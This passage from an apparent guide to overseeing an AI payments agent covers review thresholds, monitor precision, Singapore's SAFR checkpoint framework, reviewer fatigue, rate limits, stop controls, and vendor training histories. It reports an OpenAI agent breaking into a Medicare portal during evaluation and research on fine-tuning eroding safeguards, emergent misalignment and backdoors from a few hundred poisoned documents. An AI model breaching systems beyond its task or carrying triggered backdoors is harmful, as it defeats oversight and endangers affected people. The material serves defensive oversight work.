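|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.5% | 60% | €1,333 |
| Reviewers catch half as many errors | 0.5% | 30% | €2,667 |
| The supplier's bank details changed recently | 5% | 60% | €133 |
| Long-standing supplier, old account, exact match | 0.05% | 60% | €13,333 |

A single limit for all payments is therefore wasteful. The wholesaler should review small payments to new accounts but can let much larger payments to old accounts through without review. It also needs evidence for p. The upper bound on p after 600 clean test runs is 0.5 per cent, so that figure is a cautious choice for a wholesaler that has done no more testing. To find d, the wholesaler has to measure its reviewers.

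The rule treats each payment separately, whereas READY looks for the cheapest oversight policy across all cases. The rule therefore leaves out what the wholesaler can learn from a review. A clerk who finds one misread credit note may prevent the same mistake in the next hundred. If nobody reviewed payments below €1,333, the wholesaler could not estimate p for them, and a fraudster who knew the limit would send invoices for €1,300. The monthly random sample deals with both problems.

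In other cases the calculation gives the wrong answer. Suppose each payment has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a failure that costs €3 million and bankrupts the firm. Then p × L × d is €1.80, less than the €4 for a review, so the calculation favours skipping it. But the agent handles 24,000 invoices a year, which makes the chance of bankruptcy about 2.4 per cent a year. The average loss is a poor guide for a firm that cannot survive the failure. The wholesaler also could not establish that p is this small, since that would take three million clean runs. It needs a hard limit on the possible loss, such as rule 5, whatever a review costs.

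L leaves out harm to outsiders if the wholesaler counts only its own money. When the agent wrongly holds a sole trader's €900 invoice, the wholesaler loses nothing and keeps the cash for longer, but the trader may be unable to pay the rent. The assistant's calculation would also have left out the gym member who lost a place. A deployer can add an estimate of such losses to L, but the people who bear them have not agreed to the trade-off.

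The formula does not apply to rights. An applicant's claim to fair treatment is no weaker because a review costs €4 and the job pays little. X0PA, a recruitment software company in one of IMDA's case studies, keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection, so that recruiters and hiring managers make the decisions that matter most to applicants. If a person is entitled to a human decision, the deployer has to provide one regardless of the formula's result.

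### Most alerts are false

Instead of reviewing every payment above a limit, the wholesaler can let the monitor choose. Suppose the monitor detects 95 per cent of wrong payments and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of correct ones, which sounds accurate. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, a month looks like this:

| | Invoices | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10 | 9.5 |
| Correct | 1,990 | 39.8 |
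| **Total** | **2,000** | **49.3** |

Only 9.5 of about 49 alerts are real, so the monitor's precision is 19 per cent. Precision is low because correct invoices outnumber wrong ones by 199 to 1, so flagging even a small percentage of the correct ones produces many false alerts.

Catching every error would raise the monitor's precision only to 20 per cent, while cutting its false-alarm rate from 2 to 0.5 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent. Precision falls as the agent improves. If the agent's error rate dropped to 0.1 per cent and the false-alarm rate stayed at 2 per cent, fewer than 5 per cent of alerts would point to real errors. Clerks might reasonably begin to ignore alerts just as the remaining errors became harder to spot.

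If each alert paused the agent, it would stop more than twice every working day, usually unnecessarily, so a single alert should hold only one invoice. The ladder has a pause at ten alerts in one day because, with an average of 2.3 a day, that many would occur by chance less than once in 20 years. This calculation assumes that alerts are independent. One supplier's new invoice layout could set off ten at once, but that would also be worth checking.

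The alerts are useful despite their low precision. Reviewing all 49 costs about €197 a month. If the clerks recognise 60 per cent of the real errors they review, they catch 5.7 errors, at about €35 each. Reviewing all 2,000 invoices would cost €8,000 and catch six, at €1,333 each.

The review rule gives the same result. For an invoice with an alert, p is 19 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, so a review pays for itself above about €35. For an invoice without an alert, p falls to about 0.026 per cent, and a review pays for itself only above roughly €26,000. The earlier conclusion that someone should look at the average invoice therefore holds only for a wholesaler without a good monitor.

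This is a strong argument for monitoring if the 95 per cent figure is correct. However, a monitor tuned on past clerical errors may recognise few forgeries. If it detected only half of all wrong payments, reviewing an invoice without an alert would be worth the cost when the invoice was above about €2,600. The wholesaler should keep rule 3 in any case, because a fraudster will look for invoices that the monitor misses.

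### SAFR: a checkpoint before every action

Banks have the same problem with more money at stake. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, or SAFR, together with financial and technology companies. "Runtime" here means the moment when an agent tries to act. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes four components, which share one structured record called the governance envelope. If the wholesaler used SAFR, the payment at 2:10 a.m. would go through these steps:

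1. The agent fills in the governance envelope, stating what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Here it wants to release €4,800 to supplier 417 because the invoice matches order 4471.
2. The **agent identity** component checks that a registered agent is making the request. It is, so the process continues.
3. The **controls repository**, the institution's own rulebook, supplies the rules that apply. Rule 3 requires a logged phone call after a change of bank details.
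4. The **disposition engine** compares the request with the rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate to a person, execute automatically, or observe, which lets the action proceed but marks it for monitoring. It finds no logged call and escalates.
5. The **audit log** records the decision in a form that reveals later changes.

SAFR would have stopped the payment only if the wholesaler had put rule 3 into the repository. The framework provides a place for intervention criteria, but the institution has to write them.

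*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) gives more detail. Boksic writes for Treblle, which sells software for monitoring the connections between programs, so his argument that institutions need such data first also promotes its product. But he quotes the white paper closely. The disposition engine weighs five factors: whether anyone can reverse the action, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. The first four can be assessed from the action and its setting, but the last requires a record of what is normal, which a new deployment doesn't yet have.

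SAFR's criticism of current escalation also applies to the wholesaler's alert. According to Boksic, the white paper describes such escalation as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. SAFR's log records the time spent at each stage, so an assessor could see that an alert had waited ten hours.

The white paper acknowledges that the envelope has a weakness. An attacker who controls the agent's input may get the agent to submit a false but consistent account of its checks. The software should therefore look up the phone call in the clerks' own records instead of accepting the agent's statement that someone made it.

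Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install the checkpoint. In native integration, the agent produces the governance record before each action. In the gateway model, separate software intercepts an existing agent's calls. The gateway model suits the wholesaler better because the wholesaler did not build the agent, but the agent must have no other route to the bank.

SAFR's four outcomes cover the lower part of the ladder. "Observe" resembles recording with an alert, and "escalate" resembles an approval gate. Each outcome concerns one proposed action, so a deployer also needs criteria for narrowing an agent's permissions, pausing it, rolling it back or shutting it down. For example, someone should stop an agent that submits 300 forbidden payments in an hour, even if all 300 are denied and no money is lost.

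The reported trials are encouraging but provide little evidence about safety. Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026) reprints MAS's announcement, which mentions routine payments and treasury transactions within set mandates, document reviews in wealth management, and drafts of client materials. The case studies come from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC with Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. The announcement refers to greater efficiency and faster reviews, but gives no error rates, no figures for false alarms, and no comparison with agents that ran without the checkpoint. MAS plans further pilots and sandbox experiments through its new Future of Finance Institute, and these could supply such figures.

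SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it does not anticipate what future guidance will require. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it. It points out that MAS's earlier AI frameworks, beginning with its 2018 fairness and ethics principles, also started as voluntary guidance and now shape the regulator's conversations with firms. This prediction is based on past practice and concerns financial institutions in Singapore. The wholesaler is free to copy only the parts it lacks, most importantly a deadline for every escalation.

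## Check that people and stop mechanisms can act in time

If every escalation has a deadline, a doubtful payment will reach the payments supervisor, but she may still approve it without reading it. Suppose a €7,000 invoice reaches her at 4:55 p.m. with thirty others, on a screen that shows only a supplier's name, an amount and an approve button. She approves all thirty-one without checking them. An auditor could trace every approval to her, even though she made no real decision about any of the invoices.

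### What a reviewer needs

An approval is a decision only if the reviewer had a basis for refusing and was free to refuse. For the supervisor, that means five conditions (the entries are invented):

| Condition | At the wholesaler | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | One screen shows the invoice, the order, the delivery note, the account and the date of its last change | She has to open three other programs to check one payment |
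| Time | She has six minutes for each case | Approvals cluster in the last half-hour of the day |
| Competence | She knows what this supplier normally delivers and charges | She asks the agent whether the invoice is correct |
| Authority to refuse | Her refusal stops the payment, even an overdue one | A sales manager gets refused payments released by phone |
| No penalty for refusing | Her appraisal ignores delays that she caused for a good reason | She refuses less often just before appraisals |

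The EU AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, as Casper and Mindermann quote it, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button and to "disregard, override or reverse the output". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites the same article as requiring that they be able to understand the system's limitations and detect anomalies. These provisions cover what a person must be able to do with the system, but the employer largely determines whether the supervisor gets six minutes for an invoice or gets into trouble for refusing one. The wholesaler's agent is not high-risk, so the duty does not apply, but the article is still a useful checklist when the wholesaler buys software.

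Staff competence can decline after the agent arrives. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the industry analyst Fern Halper warns that junior staff whose work has gone to agents never learn the process well enough to resolve the hard cases that still reach them. This is her opinion, and she gives no measurements, but the clerks can take a precaution with little extra effort. When they check their monthly random sample of 200 payments, they can match each invoice themselves before they see the agent's answer.

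### How developers supervise their agents

A reviewer who has all of this may still trust the agent too much and accept its output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Reviewers may also develop a habit of approving requests unread, which is called approval fatigue or prompt fatigue. Dhanorkar and colleagues at Microsoft found that most empirical research on oversight used artificial checking tasks, so they asked 17 software developers how they oversee agents in their daily work.

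The researchers interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July or August 2025 and asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run. Sixteen used agents several times a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft. Much of the oversight happened before the run, when the developers listed things the agent must never delete, drafted a plan with it, and cut the job into small pieces. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, possibly because the small pieces took so little time. One developer tried to redirect an agent halfway through, but it did not get back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

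Most of the checking came afterwards, and the developers had found four ways to shorten it:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's own explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias in the last of these habits. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, shipped a feature in it after reviewing every line, because the lines "looked legit". Reviewing every line is a weak safeguard if the reviewer cannot judge the code. Another developer read and approved every line, reasoning that colleagues would rely on someone knowing exactly what the code did.

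A payments clerk could take the same shortcuts, such as reading the agent's explanation instead of the order or treating a matching total as proof that the goods arrived. The study relies on developers' own accounts, so it doesn't measure how many errors they missed. The participants were also experienced, mostly from one company, and gave their agents small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to find oversight harder, but an invoice is easier to check than a program, so clerks might do better or worse than the developers.

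Two companies that sell agents, Anthropic and Perplexity, also report fatigue. According to Casper and Mindermann, both called it a core vulnerability in their replies to a US government consultation. Customers like agents that interrupt them less, so neither company is a neutral source. Anthropic's measurements of agents in use are more mixed. Experienced users approved actions automatically more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from checking each step to watching for problems. That can work for code, which a developer can usually restore, but a payment may go through before anyone interrupts. In its work on "agent traps", Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

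### Measure the reviewers as well as the agent

If tired clerks catch only 30 per cent of errors instead of the assumed 60, a review pays for itself only on payments above about €2,667, rather than €1,333. The average invoice, at €1,800, is below the new threshold. Reviewing all 2,000 invoices would cost €8,000 a month and prevent €5,400 in losses, compared with €10,800 if the clerks caught 60 per cent of errors.

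The wholesaler can measure the real catch rate by planting errors. Someone outside the payments team alters 50 old invoices, for instance by swapping two digits of an account number, and adds them to the ordinary queue. The payment software must recognise these invoices by a hidden mark and never pay them, even if a clerk approves them. Clerks should know that these tests happen, but not when. If managers use the results against individuals, nervous clerks will protect themselves by refusing everything.

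The planted errors should be rare, because a clerk who encounters an error in every fifth case will probably look harder than one who encounters an error in every two hundredth. The clerks review about 250 invoices a month, consisting of about 49 alerts and the random sample. Fifty planted errors spread over six months would be about one case in thirty.

Suppose the clerks catch 30 of the 50, a rate of 60 per cent with a 95 per cent interval of 46 to 72 per cent. The breakdown may matter more than the total. If 25 of the cases were misread amounts and 25 were forged changes of account, the clerks might have caught 24 of the misread amounts but only 6 of the forgeries. The wholesaler should then plan on a catch rate of 24 per cent for forgeries, which are the cases most likely to lose the whole payment.

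Planted errors take months to produce a result, but the wholesaler can check the refusal rate every day. If the monitor performs as assumed, clerks who catch 60 per cent of the real errors should refuse about six alerts a month. A month without refusals means the monitor is worse than its vendor claims, the agent has improved, or the clerks are not checking the alerts. A few planted errors would help to find out which. The wholesaler should also count corrections, since a clerk may change an amount and then approve it.

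The software can log the time between a clerk opening a case and deciding it. If half the approvals come within 20 seconds, the clerk cannot have compared three documents in those cases. A long time is weak evidence of a careful check, because the clerk may have left the case open while away.

Queue length gives an earlier warning. A clerk who needs six minutes a case can review ten an hour. If twelve arrive each hour, 16 cases are waiting by the end of an eight-hour day, which is more than an hour and a half of work. She can keep up only by cutting each review to five minutes, which would lower the standard of review without any manager having decided to lower it.

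*Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, proposes a similar test for banks. They should find out where a checkpoint catches serious problems, where it changes what the agent does, and where it only adds delay. Pan accepts that a bank may need a checkpoint for its auditors even if it rarely changes anything. The wholesaler should record any such checkpoint as an audit step and not count it as preventing losses.

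### What oversight costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts human oversight at 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a customer-service agent in banking. Tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for a model, are another 20 to 25 per cent. The shares exclude fixed costs, such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. They are best read as a rough indication for one kind of agent, because McKinsey does not explain how it calculated them and earns money by advising companies on such projects. An agent that writes code uses far more tokens, which would probably make the share for oversight smaller.

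A firm that sees such a bill will want faster reviews. Suppose the wholesaler cuts each review from six minutes to three, and the clerks then catch half as many errors. The net gain from reviewing every invoice falls from €2,800 to €1,400 a month, and three more wrong payments go out. The threshold doesn't reflect this loss. It stays at €1,333 because the cost of a review and the catch rate have both halved.

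McKinsey recommends redesigning the work so that fewer cases need a person. The wholesaler could ask suppliers to print the order number on every invoice, which would remove a common reason for asking a clerk without lowering the standard of the remaining reviews.

### Forty payments a minute

Some faults are too fast for any reviewer. Suppose an error in the agent's loop makes it release 40 payments a minute, averaging €1,800, and the wholesaler needs 15 minutes to stop it (invented figures). The amount sent is the rate multiplied by the time and the average payment:

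40 × 15 × €1,800 = €1,080,000

That is 600 payments. If the payment software allowed only 20 payments an hour, five would go out in the same 15 minutes, worth €9,000. The agent could still do its normal work within this limit, since paying its usual 95 or so invoices a day would take less than five hours.

The software has to limit the agent to one payment every three minutes. A counter that resets on the hour would let the faulty agent make all 20 payments in the first 30 seconds, a total of €36,000.

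Having people respond faster would help much less. The wholesaler's ladder of responses gives the person on call five minutes to shut the agent down. Without a rate limit, the agent could make 200 payments in that time, worth €360,000. The daily limit of €150,000 would stop it after 83 payments, a little over two minutes into the fault. With the rate limit as well, the agent would need more than four hours to reach the daily limit, which leaves time to wake somebody up.

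The 15 minutes are the sum of several delays. The monitor might take three minutes to detect the fault, and a clerk might take six to read the alert. Reaching someone with authority might take another four, and the revocation might take two more to work. An assessor should ask for each time separately, because a faster monitor does not help if the alert goes to a phone that is switched off.

### A stop control the agent cannot touch

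Telling the agent to stop is the weakest method. The order reaches the model as more text, which it may misread or weigh against its task. The developer who tried to redirect an agent halfway had to restart it. Casper and Mindermann want shutdown controls to work outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system. They cite IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, that a kill switch should run on a separate control layer the agent cannot alter. They also cite Huawei's rules for agents on its HarmonyOS operating system, which forbid an agent to disable the "back" key or the function that ends a process.

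The wholesaler can cut the agent off in three places, and the order is important:

1. Block the agent's releases in the payment software. The money leaves from there, so the block works even if a token is still valid.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials, so that neither the agent nor a thief can use them elsewhere.
3. End the program that runs the loop. If someone did this alone, payments already in the queue could still go out.

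The stop control should not share a weakness with the agent. If both depend on the same login service and that service fails, the person on call cannot reach the stop control. At least two people need access to it, and the bank's emergency number should be kept outside the affected system. If the vendor hosts the agent, the wholesaler's contract also has to state who acts. Casper and Mindermann assign responsibility for halting the agent and reversing its effects on the execution environment to whoever controls that environment, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both.

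### Half-finished payments

A sudden stop will leave some payments partly complete. The clerks who take over need to know what to do with each of them:

| State at the moment of the stop | What the clerks do |
|---|---|
| Prepared but not released | Keep it on hold and check it like any other invoice |
| Sent to the bank, no reply | Ask the bank what happened before anyone tries again |
| Accepted by the bank, missing from the ledger | Record it first, or a clerk may pay the same invoice by hand |
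| Accepted and recorded, but wrong | Ask the bank for a recall at once and tell the supplier |

Casper and Mindermann point to a Google Cloud proposal for "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them together. For the wholesaler, one bundle could contain every ledger entry and memory note the agent made while handling one invoice. The bundle cannot include the bank transfer, so the agent should make the transfer last, after all the steps that a clerk could still undo.

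An agent's memory needs its own rollback. Otherwise, an agent restarted after a forged email may act again on the false note it saved. Casper and Mindermann advise developers to build memory checkpoints, which are saved copies that an operator can restore. The forged email may have arrived long before the first wrong payment, so the wholesaler would have to choose a copy saved before the email arrived.

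### Rehearse the stop

None of these times is reliable until someone has measured it. The wholesaler can stage the runaway fault in its test system, with a dummy bank, at two in the morning and without telling the person on call. In an invented example of such a drill, the monitor raises the alert after three minutes, but the person on call doesn't answer for another 22 because their phone is silenced. Finding the right instructions takes four more minutes and the revocation takes two, for a total of 31. At 40 payments a minute, 1,240 payments would go out in that time. The rate limit would reduce that to about ten, worth €18,000.

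A separate drill should use the live agent at a quiet time. The person on call blocks the agent from releasing payments, and an engineer notes the last payment that the payment software accepted and checks whether any went out later. The clerks then pay the urgent invoices by hand for an hour, and someone restarts the agent following the written procedure. Staff should repeat the drill after any change to the credentials or the payment software. They should also repeat it with the deputy in charge, because a drill that always has the same experienced supervisor on duty mostly tests her.

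### The Medicare portal: 88 days

Every time in the drill starts from an alert. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and no alert led anyone to it for weeks. The agent was researching medical spending during internal training and evaluation. It ran on an unreleased model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's products, so the case gives no rate for agents in ordinary use. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament:

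| Date (Australian Eastern Standard Time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address for public security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
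| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's security staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and the portal goes offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search some 50 petabytes of data for other incidents.

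Kwon said OpenAI waited four weeks between the internal record and the email because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. The email was still inaccurate. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but the later statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI maintains that the model did not access individual patient records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for its response as well as for the access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon told the hearing it is better to inform "even with partial information".

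The wholesaler acted faster over its €4,800, but it still requested the recall too late, almost seven and a half hours after the payment. Its plan should set deadlines for first notifying the bank's fraud desk and each affected supplier, say within an hour of discovery for the bank and within a day for the supplier. The wholesaler can state in the first notice what is still unknown and correct that notice later. Suppliers and strangers also need an inbox where they can report problems to the wholesaler, and somebody needs to read it even at weekends.

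### Does naming a person only assign blame?

A sceptic could object that all this mainly decides in advance who will take the blame, and that naming a human protects the company more than the supplier. The supervisor did not choose the vendor, design the approval screen or set the number of invoices. If she misses a forgery on a busy Friday, the log will show her name, and everyone who made those choices can point to it.

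One reply is that naming a contact also determines who acts. OpenAI's email went to a general address, where a routine sweep found it almost 36 hours later. Sending it to a particular person with a phone would not have revealed the breach sooner, but it could have saved most of that time.

Dan Leiva, founder of the advisory firm CXAmplify, accepts much of the complaint. He tells TechTarget that a company should name someone who is responsible and may declare that something is wrong without being punished, since otherwise "no one's going to push the red button". This is also a practitioner's opinion, but an assessor can check whether a company meets the requirement. She can ask about the last payment that the supervisor refused against a manager's wishes, and what happened to the payment and the supervisor.

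Responsibility can also depend on what each person has the power to change. The supervisor is responsible for a decision if she had the information and time to make it, while the finance director is responsible for the staffing, the screen and the limits. A log showing that she had 20 seconds for each case would then protect the supervisor, because the failure would lie with the person who gave her the queue.

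That works only in a firm willing to accept such a finding, and the objection holds for approvals that nobody could do well. If careful clerks with enough time still catch only 24 per cent of forged account changes, a supervisor's signature on those payments does little more than record who approved them. The wholesaler should rely on the phone call to the supplier for those payments and stop counting the supervisor's approval as a safeguard.

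## Obtain and check the model's training and fine-tuning history

The wholesaler can measure its clerks, payment software and stop control because it runs them, but other companies trained the model. In the simulated replays of the €4,800 payment, the vendor's fine-tuned model lost the money more often than the open-weight model it was built from. Something in the vendor's training made the agent easier to deceive, and the wholesaler cannot tell from its own records what it was.

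### What to ask the vendor

In pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, much of it from the web. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions and, in what is called safety training, to refuse harmful requests. A vendor may then fine-tune the model on examples of the work it will do. It may also use reward-based training, in which software scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Finally, the vendor may merge several fine-tuned versions into one, or compress the model by storing each weight with less precision so that it runs on cheaper machines.

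Any of these steps can change how the agent behaves, and a different company may have carried out each one. The wholesaler therefore asks about all of them. The vendor's answers for release 2.3 are invented, but the gaps are of a realistic kind:

| What to request | The vendor's answer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and exact version | An open-weight model with 8 billion parameters (weights), its release date and the fingerprint of its file | Nothing |
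| Summary of the base model's training data | A link to the developer's public summary: web pages, books and code | The smaller sources |
| Fine-tuning on invoices: purpose, data, responsible party | To read invoices; 400,000 scans from a contractor; the vendor's data team | How the contractor got the scans, and who could have altered them |
| Fine-tuning on tool use: purpose, data, responsible party | To operate a ledger; 60,000 recorded sessions of other customers' agents; the vendor's data team | Which customers, and whether anyone removed sessions that contained mistakes |
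| Reward-based training | "Yes, to raise the completion rate" | What earned a reward |
| Safety training, and any removal of it | The base developer's; the vendor "removed nothing" | A test of refusals after the vendor's own training |
| Merged or compressed versions | No merging; compressed to 8 bits per weight | Whether anyone tested the compressed version |
| Evaluations after the last change | 99.8 per cent of account numbers copied correctly | The vendor ran this test on release 2.2 |
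| Known failures | Handwritten amounts; credit notes longer than a page | Anything about hostile emails |
| Update policy | "Regular improvements" | A notice period, and the right to stay on an old version |

An assessor should record whether each answer is supported by a document or only by the vendor's word. A vendor that says it removed no safeguards may be sincere but wrong, because training can weaken a safeguard unintentionally.

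The gaps also help the wholesaler decide what to test. If the reward counted every invoice that the agent finished without a clerk, training discouraged the agent from holding invoices, so the wholesaler should run the most tests on cases where the agent ought to hold one. The 99.8 per cent result should not count as evidence until the vendor repeats the test on the compressed release 2.3. Without a notice period, the wholesaler might not learn that its own test results no longer applied.

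### Harmless data can weaken safeguards

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can partly undo safety training, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recounts some of the early results. Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, lost some of its safeguards after training on grade-school maths problems. Other researchers found that the examples in harmless datasets that did the most damage tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical formats. Invoices are mostly lists with numbers in them, which is a reason to check the effect of training on them, though not proof that it is harmful.

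The usual measure is the attack success rate. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines it as:

ASR(θ) = (1/|H|) × Σ 1[judge rates the model's answer to x as unsafe]

θ stands for the model's weights and H for a set of harmful requests. The sum runs over every request x in H and adds 1 for each unsafe answer, so the result is the share of harmful requests that the model answers unsafely. The judge is another language model. A model fresh from safety training scores close to zero, and the paper studies how the score rises after fine-tuning on data with no harmful content and no examples of refusals.

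The vendor's training on recorded sessions most resembles an experiment in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), in which researchers fine-tuned several models on harmless records of agents doing tasks such as navigating websites, to make the models better at such tasks. On RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky coding tasks, the fine-tuning raised an agent's completion rate for harmful tasks by 28 per cent and cut its refusals by 17 per cent. The fine-tuned agents complied with requests ranging from illegal file sharing to writing exploitable code.

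Even an improvement a customer asked for can have this effect. Experiments in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) suggest that training a model to make up fewer facts can weaken its refusals, because some of the same internal components encode information related to both. If the wholesaler complains that the agent invents order numbers, the vendor's fix could make the agent easier to talk into a bad payment.

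Researchers explain the fragility in different ways. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) cites a finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal representation. Removing that direction can eliminate refusals, and adding it can make the model refuse harmless requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* attributes the fragility to a mechanism near the model's output and suggests that this also explains why the safeguards are often recoverable. The fragility is better established than these explanations, and *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* still calls downstream customization a major point of failure.

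These benchmarks consist mostly of requests that a payments agent will never receive, and none of the experiments measured whether a fine-tuned agent pays more forged invoices. Because the base model is public, the wholesaler can test this itself by sending the same 600 hostile emails to the base model and to release 2.3, with the same prompt and tools. If the base model resists 580 of them and release 2.3 resists only 510 (invented figures), the vendor's training has probably made the agent less resistant to such emails, even if the vendor didn't intend that.

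It also helps to know which safeguards the base model's developer relied on. Casper and Mindermann describe the safeguards of open-weight models as relatively easy to remove, and say careful filtering of the training data is the hardest to undo. It is harder to make a model do something dangerous if it never learned how than if it learned how and was then trained to refuse.

### Narrow training can change behaviour broadly

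Fine-tuning can also alter behaviour that has no obvious connection with the training data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues trained models on answers containing code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model.

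In the control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The same kind of code had different consequences depending on the purpose it seemed to serve. A vendor that names only its data files therefore leaves out important information, so the wholesaler's list also asks for the purpose of each stage.

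*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the experiment on four model families (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5). In each family, the researchers compared the original model with two versions they trained further, one on insecure code and one on secure code, using the same settings. They asked every version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the 240 answers from each version. Alignment fell in all four families after training on insecure code. The direction of this result is more reliable than its exact size, because eight questions are a small sample of what a model may be asked and the judge belongs to one of the families tested.

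Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that after narrow training a model may answer some questions badly and others much as before, so an assessor who asks the wrong questions could see nothing unusual. The researchers could partly predict the affected questions from the model's internal activity before that training, which suggests that the base model influences where a fine-tuned model will fail. They also tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset, but found none that taught the task as well while keeping the model better aligned.

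A payments agent is unlikely to have been trained on sabotaged code, but the vendor's 60,000 sessions may include many in which an agent paid first and checked later. A model could learn carelessness from these sessions as well as how to operate a ledger. Whether that carelessness would spread to other tasks, as the effects of training on insecure code can, is an open question.

### A few hundred documents can plant a backdoor

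All of this can happen without bad intent, but in data poisoning an attacker deliberately slips chosen examples into the training data. One common aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, for instance 0.1 per cent, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

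Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more clean text, and for the two smallest sizes the researchers also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter models' training tokens.

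Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The researchers planted a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. When they raised Llama's clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack worked about as well as before, because its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the Llama model still refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as a model trained without poisoned data.

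That last result is why good test scores cannot replace a training history. The upper bound on the failure rate from a series of clean runs covers only inputs like those tested. Whoever planted the trigger can put it on an invoice at any time, but a tester who does not know it will almost certainly never type it.

Souly and colleagues leave open whether a behaviour more complex than producing gibberish, such as a malicious action by an agent in a certain situation, would need more data. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives a commercial model's instruction and safety training. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Their largest model is also small by current standards.

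They note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have done less work on how feasible this is than on how feasible it is to alter web pages. Suppose someone had planted 250 poisoned scans among the contractor's 400,000, or one in 1,600. If the vendor's staff inspected 1,000 scans at random, they would have about a 54 per cent chance of seeing no poisoned ones, and they might not recognise one if they saw it. It is more useful to ask who could add or change files, and whether the vendor kept fingerprints of the files it received.

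### Signatures and bills of materials

The vendor can support some of its answers with a signature. It computes a fingerprint of the model file and signs the fingerprint with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the file came from the vendor and hasn't been changed since. This protects against an attacker who swaps the file on a download server. It does not show how the vendor trained the model, so a signed model may still be poisoned.

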